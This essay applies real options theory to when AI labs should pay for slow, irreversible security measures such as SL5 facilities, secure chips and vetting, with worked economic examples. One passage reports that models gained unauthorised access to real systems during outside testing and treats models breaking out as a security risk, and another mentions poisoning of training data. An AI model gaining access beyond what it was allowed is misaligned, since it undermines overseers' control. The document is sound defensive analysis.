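# Real options and the timing of irreversible security investment at AI labs

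## High security at AI labs and the question of when to pay for it

Real options theory is the branch of economics that deals with investments a firm can postpone. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make, postpone, expand or abandon an investment in a real asset, such as a mine or a power station. The ability to postpone is worth most when the firm cannot recover the money once spent, and when waiting will bring information about whether it needs the investment.

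Security for the most advanced AI models is an investment of this kind. The strongest attackers facing the labs that train these models are the intelligence services of large states. Defending against them takes specially constructed buildings, specially designed hardware and carefully vetted staff. A lab can start on such a facility now or wait until it is clearer when its models will need one.

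A lab's models will need higher security once they reach some level of ability, the threshold capability, but the date on which they will reach it, the arrival date, is uncertain. The lead time, from the decision to build a security measure to the day it works, can run to years. A lab that starts too early may pay for a facility that is half-used or no longer suits the models and chips inside it. A lab that starts too late goes through a period of exposure, in which a model above the threshold capability exists without the security it needs. A thief who copies the model during that period has it permanently.

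### What a lab has to protect, and from whom

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. The weights condense the computing power, data and research that went into training, while running the finished model is cheap: RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, put the cost for models of that time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief also escapes the lab's safeguards. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, pointed out that whoever steals the weights can remove the safety training that the lab put in. One property of weights does favour the defender. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy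 and Strategy, a think tank.)

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, examines the security of research secrets, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Such an insight may sit in source code, a chat message or an engineer's head, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal it. The study lists 44 ways of stealing insights, compared with the 38 that RAND had listed for model weights. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that few people know the whole of anything important, but this slows research down.

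The third thing at stake is the integrity of training. An attacker who plants corrupted data or secretly alters a training run may do more damage than one who steals the trained model. Thiergart argued that sabotage would matter even if a rival country had caught up and had little left to steal, because rivals have the strongest reason to slow each other down when they are level. She was unsure how long a lab would need to recover, and thought it could take days, weeks or months.

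A lab's own models are possible attackers too. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured third-party environment and to faults in the models' behaviour, and does not count the company's internal security as a cause. Even so, the company now treats the risk of its models breaking out of its own systems, along with the risk of theft, as a reason for stronger security.

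What a lab has to build depends partly on which of these assets it chooses to protect. The US government has detailed construction rules, called ICD 705, for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) bases the choice of which of these rules an AI facility should follow on whether the lab fears only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, the theft of research secrets and models that act on their own. A lab that builds for the narrower purpose and later changes its mind has to retrofit the facility with more security.

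### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels (SLs) to give labs and governments a common scale. It interviewed 32 experts from labs, the security industry and government, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and estimated which methods of theft each class could carry out. Each level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

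| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
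| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network for the weights, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much the attacking state wants the target. An SL4 system should cope with operations that a leading state can run more than a hundred times a year. SL5 concerns the handful of operations that such a state prioritises, using a team that tailors its research to one organisation. RAND defines an SL5 system only as one that could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of these priority operations.

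Security at this level is very inconvenient. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. There is no back door for recovering a lost encryption key. Engineers may not plug in an outside device to diagnose a failure, even if the service stays down as a result. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that labs would probably need help from the national security community.

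The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2, but much less on the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If the second group is right, security spending can delay such an operation and make it more expensive but can't stop it, which lowers the return on the investment.

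The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of lab engineers, government security specialists and data-centre operators founded in March 2025, has drafted a standard for the top level. Thiergart, who leads the group, and her co-authors published version 0.1 in March 2026. Its threat model is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and can draw on state infrastructure and on access built up over decades. Reading that budget as the sum a state would have to raise understates the danger because, as RAND observed, a state that already owns the tools pays far less for one more operation than it paid to develop them.

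The main use case in the standard is a lab that is close to fully automating AI research and development. Thiergart and colleagues argue that, at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from doing research inside the lab and less from serving customers. If the model can also speed up the development of its successors, rival states have strong reasons to take it or stop it. The shift to internal work also makes isolation less of a burden, since a model used mainly by its owner needs the internet less.

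Not everyone recommends SL5 at this point. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace for reasons that probably include automation. For that threshold, the policy recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry, adjusted to the strongest attackers outside any credible safety agreement. Anthropic adds that it cannot promise to follow the recommendation on its own, because a lab that stops to build defences may fall behind less careful rivals. A lab therefore has to decide which security level the threshold capability requires, as well as when its models will reach it, and the choice of level considerably affects the cost.

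The arrival date may be close. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. In August 2026 the company also reported signs that its models were improving faster than before at automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Task Force is working towards SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

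### Where the labs stand in 2026

Labs have good reason not to publish the state of their defences, so outsiders rely mostly on informed judgement. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated, from her contacts with the companies, that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few had perhaps begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written after April 2026, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It reports that Anthropic already uses some individual SL4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit in the network's software, whereas SL4 requires hardware. The commentary found less public detail about OpenAI.

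Together, the two estimates suggest a gain of about one level in a year. But each is one observer's view, and Anthropic's own documents do not place the company on RAND's scale. In its roadmap, Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but that it cannot assure any specific level of protection against future attackers.

Reported lapses support the same conclusion. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, outside their assigned work. The path stayed open for several weeks. Nobody took weights or entered the core network, so the episode provides little evidence about how hard the weights are to steal. But contractors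 are far weaker opponents than those in the SL5 threat model.

The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the SL5 taskforce, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at the labs does not reach SL5. It thinks that, on the default path, automated AI research will probably arrive before the labs reach that level. IAPS likewise concluded that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

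Government standards are at an early stage. In the summer of 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary draft on AI data-centre security, open for comment until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the draft covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and personnel to a related initiative. The draft therefore gives a lab planning a secure site little help with the parts that take longest.

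### Measures that take weeks and measures that take years

Some security improvements mostly require configuration changes and staff time. In early April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to harden its systems. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and required internal services to verify each other's identity. Individual changes like these can take effect within weeks, and most of the teams involved had met their targets by early summer. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. But the engineers could go back afterwards, and a lab can decide to do this kind of work fairly late.

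A lab cannot quickly add a building with shielded rooms or chips with stronger protections. Thiergart and colleagues devoted the first version of their standard to requirements that a lab must plan years in advance: facility construction, hardware procurement and the build-up of organisational skills such as vetting. AI chips are perhaps the clearest case. The standard calls for chips that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of that protection still depends on the computer's main processor, and the commercial designs are not intended to resist physical attack. Chip makers settle such features while they design a new generation, so a lab that asks for them later has to wait for the next one.

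A busy lab is also tempted to put off the slow measures. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives a small example. In February 2026 the company planned a miniature research environment under extreme security, with an isolated network and matching physical controls. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase, a list of components with costs and timelines, from 15 May to 30 September, because it wanted the same people for its broader hardening work. By then it had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to see how much they would reduce productivity, but it had largely set aside the physical controls. The choice was defensible because the broader work gave protection sooner, but it meant that the part with the longest lead time started later.

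In 2024, RAND advised labs to generally complete one security level before spending on the next, but it made an exception for a lab that must climb several levels in a few years. It advised such a lab to identify the higher-level measures it cannot rush and start them in parallel. The Task Force's strategy is similar. Labs would do the slow work early so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to.

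Labs cannot yet buy finished solutions for some security measures. The draft standard leaves open whether private vetting of staff can ever suffice without government involvement, whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. A lab that waits may therefore learn what an SL5 facility should look like, as well as when it will need one.

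### Present value and the rule to invest

The standard way to judge an investment is to set its cost against its benefits after allowing for time. A dollar that arrives in two years is worth less than a dollar today, because today's dollar can earn a return in between. The present value of a future sum is the amount that would grow into that sum if someone invested it now. The discount rate is the yearly rate of return in this calculation, and firms usually base it on what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk. For a sum B that arrives after t years, with a discount rate r:

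present value = B / (1 + r)^t

The net present value of an investment is the present value of everything it brings in, minus the present value of everything it costs.

Suppose, for illustration, that a lab can pay $100 million today for a secure facility that opens in two years. Without it, the lab faces a 15 per cent chance of a theft at that time that would cost $1,320 million. The facility lowers the chance to 5 per cent. The expected saving is 10 per cent of $1,320 million, or $132 million, two years from now. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, its present value is 132 / 1.21, about $109 million, and the net present value is about $9 million. The textbook rule is to invest if the net present value is positive, so this lab should build.

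The rule only narrowly favours building. At a discount rate of 15 per cent, the saving is worth slightly less than $100 million today and the rule no longer favours building. The same happens at 10 per cent if the facility cuts the chance of theft by nine percentage points instead of ten, and nobody can estimate the odds of a state operation that precisely. The result also depends on whose losses are counted. IAPS expects private firms to underinvest in security because part of the harm from a breach falls on competitors and on national security. A government that added those harms to the $1,320 million would find a much stronger case for the same facility.

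The rule has another limit that better estimates would not remove. It compares building today with never building, but a lab can usually also build next year, after seeing another year of progress in its models.

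## The value of waiting before an irreversible investment

A security contract shows how much being able to decide later can be worth. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn published the example in 2003, and Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) retell and extend it in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*. A company can hire consultants to prevent breaches during its budget year. They charge $1,000,000 for the year or any part of it, with no refunds. Their work will save the company either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal odds, and after one month the company will know which.

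If the company hires them now, it can expect to save $120,000 a month, or $1,440,000 over the year, which leaves $440,000 after the $1,000,000 fee. (The example ignores interest because it covers only one year.) The net present value is positive, so under the textbook rule the company should hire. But the company can also wait a month and hire only if the savings turn out to be high. It then gets 11 months at $200,000 for the same fee, a gain of $1,200,000. If the savings turn out to be low, it does not hire, since 11 months at $40,000 would not cover the fee. Each outcome has a probability of one half, so waiting has an expected value of $600,000. The $160,000 difference is the option value of waiting, which is the gain from being able to decide later with more information instead of now.

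If a company hires at once and the savings turn out to be low, it has paid $1,000,000 for protection worth $480,000. Waiting avoids an even chance of that $520,000 loss, an expected benefit of $260,000. But if the savings turn out to be high, a company that waited has gone without a month of protection worth $200,000. The chance of this is also even, so the expected cost is $100,000, and the net value of waiting is $160,000.

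### Four conditions for waiting to have value

Waiting is worthwhile in this example because the fee is a sunk cost once paid, the size of the savings is uncertain, a month's wait provides the missing information, and the consultants will still be available then on the same terms. If any of these four conditions fails, the company should hire at once.

Suppose first that the consultants offer a full refund after one month. The company can hire them now and take the refund if the savings are low. Hiring now is then worth $720,000, more than the $600,000 from waiting, because the company gets a month of protection whatever happens. McDonald and Siegel (1982) make the general point in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that if a firm could always recover the cost, waiting would have no value.

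If instead the company already knew that it would save $120,000 a month, waiting would forfeit the first month's savings and reduce the gain from $440,000 to $320,000. The result is the same if the savings are uncertain but the first month reveals nothing about them. Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that uncertainty has no effect on the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

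The value of waiting also depends on whether the opportunity will still be available. If the consultants might take another client in the meantime, the $600,000 falls in proportion to the chance of losing them. If the chance that they will still be available is below 73 per cent, the company does better to hire now.

A lab considering a secure facility meets these conditions only in part. It can't recover most of the money once spent, the arrival date is uncertain, and progress in the lab's own models brings information about that date whether or not the lab builds. But a lab can answer some questions only by building something, as Anthropic did with its prototype environments. Part of the opportunity also expires, because a lab that misses the design stage of one chip generation can't get the same features a year later.

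Information can also come from other firms. Gordon and colleagues suppose the company joins a group whose members report their breaches to each other. These reports let it estimate early whether its savings will be high or low, and the estimate is right 85 per cent of the time. If the estimate is high, the company hires at once, and otherwise it waits a month and checks. This plan is worth $646,000, which is $46,000 more than waiting in every case. If the estimate is right with probability a, the plan's value in thousands of dollars is 360a + 340, so it beats waiting once a exceeds about 72 per cent. A perfect estimate would add only $100,000 to the value of waiting, because it only recovers the month of high savings that waiting would lose half the time.

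Gordon and colleagues conclude that sharing information should make firms invest in security earlier, since it reduces the uncertainty that makes delay attractive. They acknowledge that their evidence is a hypothetical example, and the conclusion depends on the signals being quite accurate. They expect the best signals to come from firms in the same industry.

### Why only bad news gives waiting its value

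Bernanke derived the general rule behind the consultants example. A firm should make an irreversible investment if and only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, a month's delay costs $100,000 and the expected mistake is $260,000, so the company should wait.

The mistake side of this rule does not depend on the size of the possible gains, which is surprising at first. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) helps explain why with the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50 for good, with equal odds, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Building now has a net present value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price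 rises has a net present value of $386, so the option value of waiting is $86.

If the good price rises from $150 to $200, building now is worth $550 and waiting is worth $636, so the option value is still $86. If the good price stays at $150 but the bad price falls from $50 to $30, building now is worth only $200 while waiting is still worth $386, and the option value rises to $186.

If the good outcome gets better, building now and waiting both gain the same amount, because once the price has risen, the firm that waited builds too and earns the same profits from then on as the firm that built at once. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains the result this way and traces the name to the 1983 version of Bernanke's article. For a given current return, the decision to wait depends on how bad the bad outcomes are, not on how good the good ones are. Bernanke noted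 that, awkwardly for the net present value rule, it can be right to go ahead with a project whose net present value is barely positive and put off another whose net present value is enormous, if the second could go badly wrong and the first could not.

Waiting is valuable because a lab may receive bad news, meaning news that would have made it regret building. The threshold capability might arrive years later than expected, or arrive on time but call for a different defence. If the capability might arrive early, the case for waiting is weaker, because delay could do more harm. A lab therefore can't conclude that it should wait longer just because forecasters have become less certain in both directions about the arrival date.

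Suppose the invented lab, with its $100 million facility to build and $1,320 million to lose in a theft, has a 30 per cent chance of learning within a year that it needs a different design. If changing the finished facility would waste $50 million, waiting a year saves an expected $15 million, or about 1.1 per cent of the loss from a theft. The lab should therefore build now if a year's delay raises the chance of theft by more than about 1.1 percentage points, even though it may well have to change the design. These figures are invented and leave out lead times. But when a theft would cost so much more than the facility, a small increase in the risk of theft is enough to outweigh a fairly large chance of wasted construction.

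### How large a margin to demand

In the examples so far, all the uncertainty disappears after one month or one year. Forecasts of AI capability are unlikely to settle so neatly. McDonald and Siegel (1986) studied a project whose value never stops changing, and *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, treats this kind of model at length. A firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time and receive a project worth V. The value V follows a geometric Brownian motion, a random path on which the percentage change over any short period is independent of what went before:

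dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the expected yearly growth rate of the project's value, σ is the volatility of that value (the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes), and dz is a random shock that averages zero. The firm always knows the project's current value but is uncertain about its future value.

The best plan is to wait until V reaches a threshold V* and then to invest at once:

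V* = I · β / (β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² )

Here r is the interest rate on a riskless investment. The cost of delay, δ, is the return investors require from a project of this risk minus the growth rate α. It is the share of V that the firm gives up each year by holding the right to invest instead of the project itself. The number β has no everyday meaning, but it is always greater than 1, so V* is always greater than I.

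The formula comes from asking what the right to invest is worth. Call this worth F(V). Until the firm uses the right, it earns nothing from it except a rise in its value. If that rise has to match the return that investors could get elsewhere, F must satisfy

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0

where F′ is the slope of F and F″ the rate at which the slope changes. The solution is F = A·V^β, with A a constant. At the threshold, the right must be worth exactly what the firm gets by using it, so A·V*^β = V* − I. The slopes of the two sides must also be equal there, so β·A·V*^(β−1) = 1. Otherwise the firm could do better by moving the threshold a little. The slope condition implies that A·V*^β = V*/β, and combining this with the condition on values gives V*/β = V* − I, which rearranges to the formula for V*.

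With r and δ both at 4 per cent and σ at 20 per cent, (r − δ)/σ² is zero and 2r/σ² is 2. That makes β = 1/2 + √2.25 = 2 and V* = 2I, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. McDonald and Siegel found that this threshold is right for reasonable parameter values. The table shows how the threshold changes with volatility and the cost of delay, with r held at 4 per cent.

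| Volatility σ | Cost of delay δ | β | Value at which to invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 3.37 | 1.42 × cost |
| 20% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.00 × cost |
| 30% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.76 × cost |
| 20% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.39 × cost |
| 20% | 20% | 9.22 | 1.12 × cost |

More volatility raises the margin by which a project's value must exceed its cost to justify investing now, and a higher cost of delay, δ, lowers it. As δ grows without limit, the margin vanishes and the ordinary net present value rule applies again. Pindyck compares δ to the dividend on a share. Someone who holds an option to buy the share gets no dividends, so a high dividend is a reason to buy sooner. He also compares δ to the rent an investor forgoes by waiting to invest in an apartment building.

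The return on a secure facility is the losses it prevents. V is the present value of those losses, and δ is the share of V that the lab loses by waiting a year. In an illustrative case, a facility costs $100 million and prevents losses worth $200 million. If each year without it costs the lab $8 million in expected losses, δ is 4 per cent and the facility has only just reached the threshold. If each year costs $40 million, δ is 20 per cent, the threshold is about $112 million, and the lab should have built the facility some time ago.

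These losses should include the harm to others that IAPS expects private firms to neglect. Gordon and colleagues interviewed eight executives in charge of security at telecommunications, power and financial firms, and found that firms gave this harm very little thought. A lab that does the same underestimates both the losses from delay and the value of its facility, so it waits too long.

The formula can also account for an opportunity that suddenly disappears. McDonald and Siegel show that a constant yearly chance of this has the same effect as adding that chance to the discount rate. Theft of a model during the wait is one example, since a new facility can no longer protect a model that someone has already copied. With the parameters that gave a threshold of twice the cost, a 10 per cent yearly chance of theft lowers the threshold to about 1.46 times the cost.

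The model still describes a lab poorly in one respect, because it keeps δ constant. A lab's losses from delay are close to nothing before its models reach the threshold capability and may be very large soon afterwards. A lab that estimates δ from its recent experience will therefore conclude that it loses little by waiting, right up until its models reach the threshold. It has to estimate the losses from delay from what its next models will be able to do.

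More uncertainty about a date can lead a firm to invest sooner, whereas in the standard model more uncertainty about a value leads to more delay. In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda examine a firm that is about to launch a product in a market that will grow until some unknown date and then decline. In their numerical example, they kept the average date at 2 and raised the variance from 5 to 40. The best time to enter fell from 0.58 to 0.20, while the value of the opportunity rose from 560 to 627 and then fell to 598. The main risk for the firm is that the market turns just after it invests. A wider spread of dates can reduce this risk because it moves some of the probability to much earlier or much later dates.

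The example doesn't carry over directly, because its unknown event makes the investment worse, while the arrival of the threshold capability makes a secure facility more useful. But it weakens a common argument for delay. Wide disagreement among forecasters about the arrival date doesn't by itself mean that a lab should wait.

### Models of security investment

A few researchers have modeled the threat explicitly. *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment* (Tatsumi and Goto, 2010) extends Gordon and Loeb's well-known model, in which a firm chooses how much to spend on reducing its vulnerability, by letting the firm also choose when to invest. If the threat tends to rise over time, the firm invests later and spends more, and if it tends to fall, the firm invests immediately and spends less. More effective security technology leads the firm to invest earlier and spend less, while high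 vulnerability has a mixed effect.

The advice to delay the defence when the threat is growing is consistent with the role of δ, though it seems perverse. When the value of protection is growing quickly, a firm gives up relatively little by waiting, and it can buy a larger defence when the threat is larger. This makes sense for a company that can buy protection on the day it needs it, but it is dangerous for a lab, because the threat to its models is almost certainly rising and SL5 facilities take years to build.

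Goto and Tatsumi later relaxed some of the assumptions. Goto and Tatsumi (2012) allowed a firm to invest several times, with a cost for each adjustment, and found that it then invests earlier. *Rational Theory of Information Security Battle* (Goto and Tatsumi, 2016) added an attacker who also chooses when to move. The defender can often act first, but largely because attackers have no reason to go after targets with little to steal, so a leading lab cannot count on the same advantage.

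*An Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (Chronopoulos, Panaousis and Grossklags, 2017) models a firm that earns a steady income from a project while cyberattacks impose a cost that follows a geometric Brownian motion. A security control that would improve the project, such as a software patch, becomes available at a random time. The chance of its arrival in any short interval is constant and does not depend on the attacks or the firm's actions. The firm can shut the project down and, once a control exists, pay to install it and restart the project.

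They first consider a firm that has no prospect of a control and can only close for good. In their numerical example, under the ordinary net present value rule, the firm would close when the cost of attacks reaches 27. Because closing is irreversible and the cost might fall again, the firm should wait longer. Under their formula, it should close at 36 if the cost's volatility is 10 per cent and at 45 if the volatility is 20 per cent.

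A firm that expects a new security control to let it reopen more safely shuts down sooner, because shutting down is no longer final. The prospect of a control is worth most when the control is likely to arrive soon and the cost of attacks is very uncertain. For an AI lab, the closest equivalent to a shutdown is a pause in training or in the use of a model while the lab improves its security. On this reasoning, a lab with a defence on the way can pause more readily than one with nothing to wait for.

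Two assumptions limit the comparison. In the model, a suspended firm loses only its income from the project, but a lab that pauses may also lose ground to its rivals, which is why Anthropic declined to promise that it would stop unilaterally. The model also assumes that new controls appear at random, without anyone having to order them. That may be realistic for software patches, but chip makers are unlikely to design protections against state attackers unless a large customer asks for them early. If every lab waits for better hardware, it may not be developed.

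Chronopoulos and colleagues also object that the wait-and-see example covers a single decision and derives no general rule, although attacks come one after another. They add that it treats information as the only benefit of waiting, when better controls may appear in the meantime. Both objections are fair. The prospect of better controls is a second reason to wait, and it may be the stronger one for a lab that cannot yet buy parts of an SL5 system.

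### Losses that a firm can learn from

In all of these security models, including that of Chronopoulos and colleagues, breaches are a regular business expense. The firm suffers repeated losses, sees how large they are and can still respond. Chronopoulos and colleagues describe the original wait-and-see strategy as waiting for a non-catastrophic incident and then investing in defences.

The consultants example works because breaches happen repeatedly, so one month is enough to show the company whether protection will save it $40,000 or $200,000 a month. The theft of a frontier model is a rare, single event, so a period without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab thinks its monthly chance of such a theft is either 0.5 or 2 per cent, and considers the two equally likely. After a year with no theft detected, the probability of the higher figure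 falls only from 50 to about 45 per cent if the lab would notice every theft, and to about 48 per cent if it would notice only half. Learning the risk from its own losses would take the lab many years.

A lab also can't be sure it would notice the theft of its model weights. Target, the American retailer, had firewalls, intrusion detection and a recent certificate of compliance with the card industry's security standards when thieves broke into its systems in late 2013. They began taking payment card details on 27 November and stole about 40 million. Gordon and colleagues report that Target learned of the theft on 12 December, when the US Justice Department told it about suspicious activity involving cards used in its stores. Stolen cards are noticed because thieves spend money with them, but a state that copies model weights has strong reasons to keep quiet, so the lab might find out very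 late or not at all.

Target could also recover from its breach. It offered customers new cards and free credit monitoring, and it planned to speed up an investment of about $100 million in more secure card technology. Gordon and colleagues studied major breaches at Target, the retailer Neiman Marcus, the security firm RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Such breaches often hurt a company's earnings in the same year, but the long-term effect on measures such as its share price was usually not significant. The companies spent much more on security immediately after a breach. Waiting for a breach and then reacting may be a reasonable policy for firms like these, at least if one ignores the harm to their customers.

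The theory assumes that a decision to wait can be reversed. McDonald and Siegel illustrate this with a canal through the Everglades, the Florida wetlands. Building the canal would permanently damage the ecology, whereas a government that delays can still build it later. This is why the theory requires the benefits of building to exceed the costs by a margin. A lab that delays building a secure facility can also reverse its decision, but only until someone steals the model.

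## Spending that cannot be recovered and theft that cannot be undone

Environmental economists have studied this conflict since the 1970s. A government that makes power stations install filters can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, but a government that waits may find the lakes beyond repair. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, pointed out that sunk costs favour waiting for more information, while irreversible damage favours acting early. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits ignores both effects, so it favours action too readily when the main risk is wasted money and too reluctantly when the main risk is permanent damage. Pindyck calls the permanent damage that early action prevents a "sunk benefit".

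### The value of keeping a choice open

The argument for protecting what can't be restored goes back to two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry. A society deciding whether to develop wild land now or later can still build on a preserved valley in ten years, but it can't get the valley back after building on it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument in its simplest form, with two periods and a society that learns the future benefits of development and preservation at the start of the second.

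Suppose, for illustration, that in the second period a developed valley will be worth $50 million and a preserved one either $20 million or $100 million, with equal odds. A planner who works with averages puts the preserved valley at $60 million. But a planner who preserves it now and decides later will keep it if it proves to be worth $100 million and build on it otherwise, so the expected value is $75 million. The extra $15 million is the quasi-option value, which is the value of the information that a decision-maker can still use because they have not yet made an irreversible commitment. In general,

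quasi-option value = E[max{B₂(0,θ), B₂(1,θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0,θ)], E[B₂(1,θ)]}

Here B₂(1,θ) is the second-period benefit of developed land, B₂(0,θ) is that of preserved land, θ is the unknown factor that determines both, and E is the expected value. The quantity is never negative, because a planner who learns θ first can always make the choice they would have made without knowing it. In the example, it means that building now must bring at least $25 million more in the first period than preserving does, instead of $10 million.

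Fisher shows that quasi-option value is mathematically the same as the option value of waiting. The concept applies to two irreversible commitments a lab can make. The lab commits money when it builds a secure facility, and it risks a theft it cannot undo when it trains a model above the threshold capability without that facility. If the lab later finds that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it can restrict or retrain the model, but this achieves much less once a thief has a copy. Early security therefore also has quasi-option value, because it lets the lab act on what it learns about its own model. A lab that delays the model until the facility is ready keeps both choices open, but it may fall behind its rivals.

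### When damage outweighs cost

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) uses a numerical example to work out which consideration is stronger. A policy that costs $2 billion would stop emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, the government will learn whether that figure will be $10 or $30 from then on, each equally likely. The discount rate is 4 per cent, and 2 per cent of the pollutant disappears each year. The net present value of acting now is $0.5 billion, so under the ordinary rule the government would act now.

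If the government waits ten years and then acts only if the damage is high, it saves $2 billion now and has an even chance of spending it later. The expected saving is worth $1.330 billion today. But ten more years of emissions cost $0.824 billion, and if the damage turns out to be low, the government never acts, and the emissions after that cost an expected $0.419 billion. The extra damage from waiting totals $1.243 billion, so waiting is slightly better. The table shows how the result changes when Pindyck varies the decay rate or the spread of possible damage.

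| Pollutant that disappears each year | Possible future damage per ton | Expected saving from waiting | Extra damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| 1% | $10 or $30 | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
| 2% | $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait |
| 1% | $0 or $40 | $1.330 billion | $0.989 billion | Wait |

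Halving the decay rate reverses the decision, because the damage then lasts longer. A wider range of possible damage favours waiting even though the average stays at $20, because a government that acts now may regret the whole expense if the pollutant proves harmless. This is Bernanke's rule about bad news applied to public policy.

No general rule determines whether unrecoverable spending or permanent theft should weigh more in the timing of an investment. Pindyck reports Charles Kolstad's (1992) finding that faster learning justifies lower emissions at first if cutting them involves no sunk cost, but has an ambiguous effect if part of the cost is sunk. According to Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, the sunk-cost effect is often larger. These results are a reason to be cautious about arguing that a lab must invest early simply because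 theft is permanent.

*Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) compares the point at which damage becomes irreversible with the point at which preventing it becomes worth the sunk cost. Society can avoid the damage if paying for prevention becomes worthwhile first. Otherwise, it has good economic reasons to hold back until it is too late. The paper applies this to Asian carp, which have spread up the Mississippi towards the Great Lakes. Nobody expects to be able to remove the fish once they establish themselves there, but the proposed barriers also involve large sunk costs.

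For a lab, the point of no return is roughly when a capable state makes stealing its models a top priority and succeeds. Suppose the invented lab waits to build its $100 million facility until the facility would prevent $200 million in losses. If a state steals the models when that figure is only $150 million, the lab will not have built the facility yet. A lab that foresaw the attack would count it as a cost of delay and build sooner, so the danger is greatest for a lab that takes its required margin of benefit over cost from a standard formula.

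### Which parts of the comparison hold

The comparison with pollution rests on three claims about theft. The most certain is that a lab can't recall a stolen copy of its weights. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that a thief can compress, carry off or retrain a copy. In this sense, theft is more permanent than most pollution, which thins out when emissions stop.

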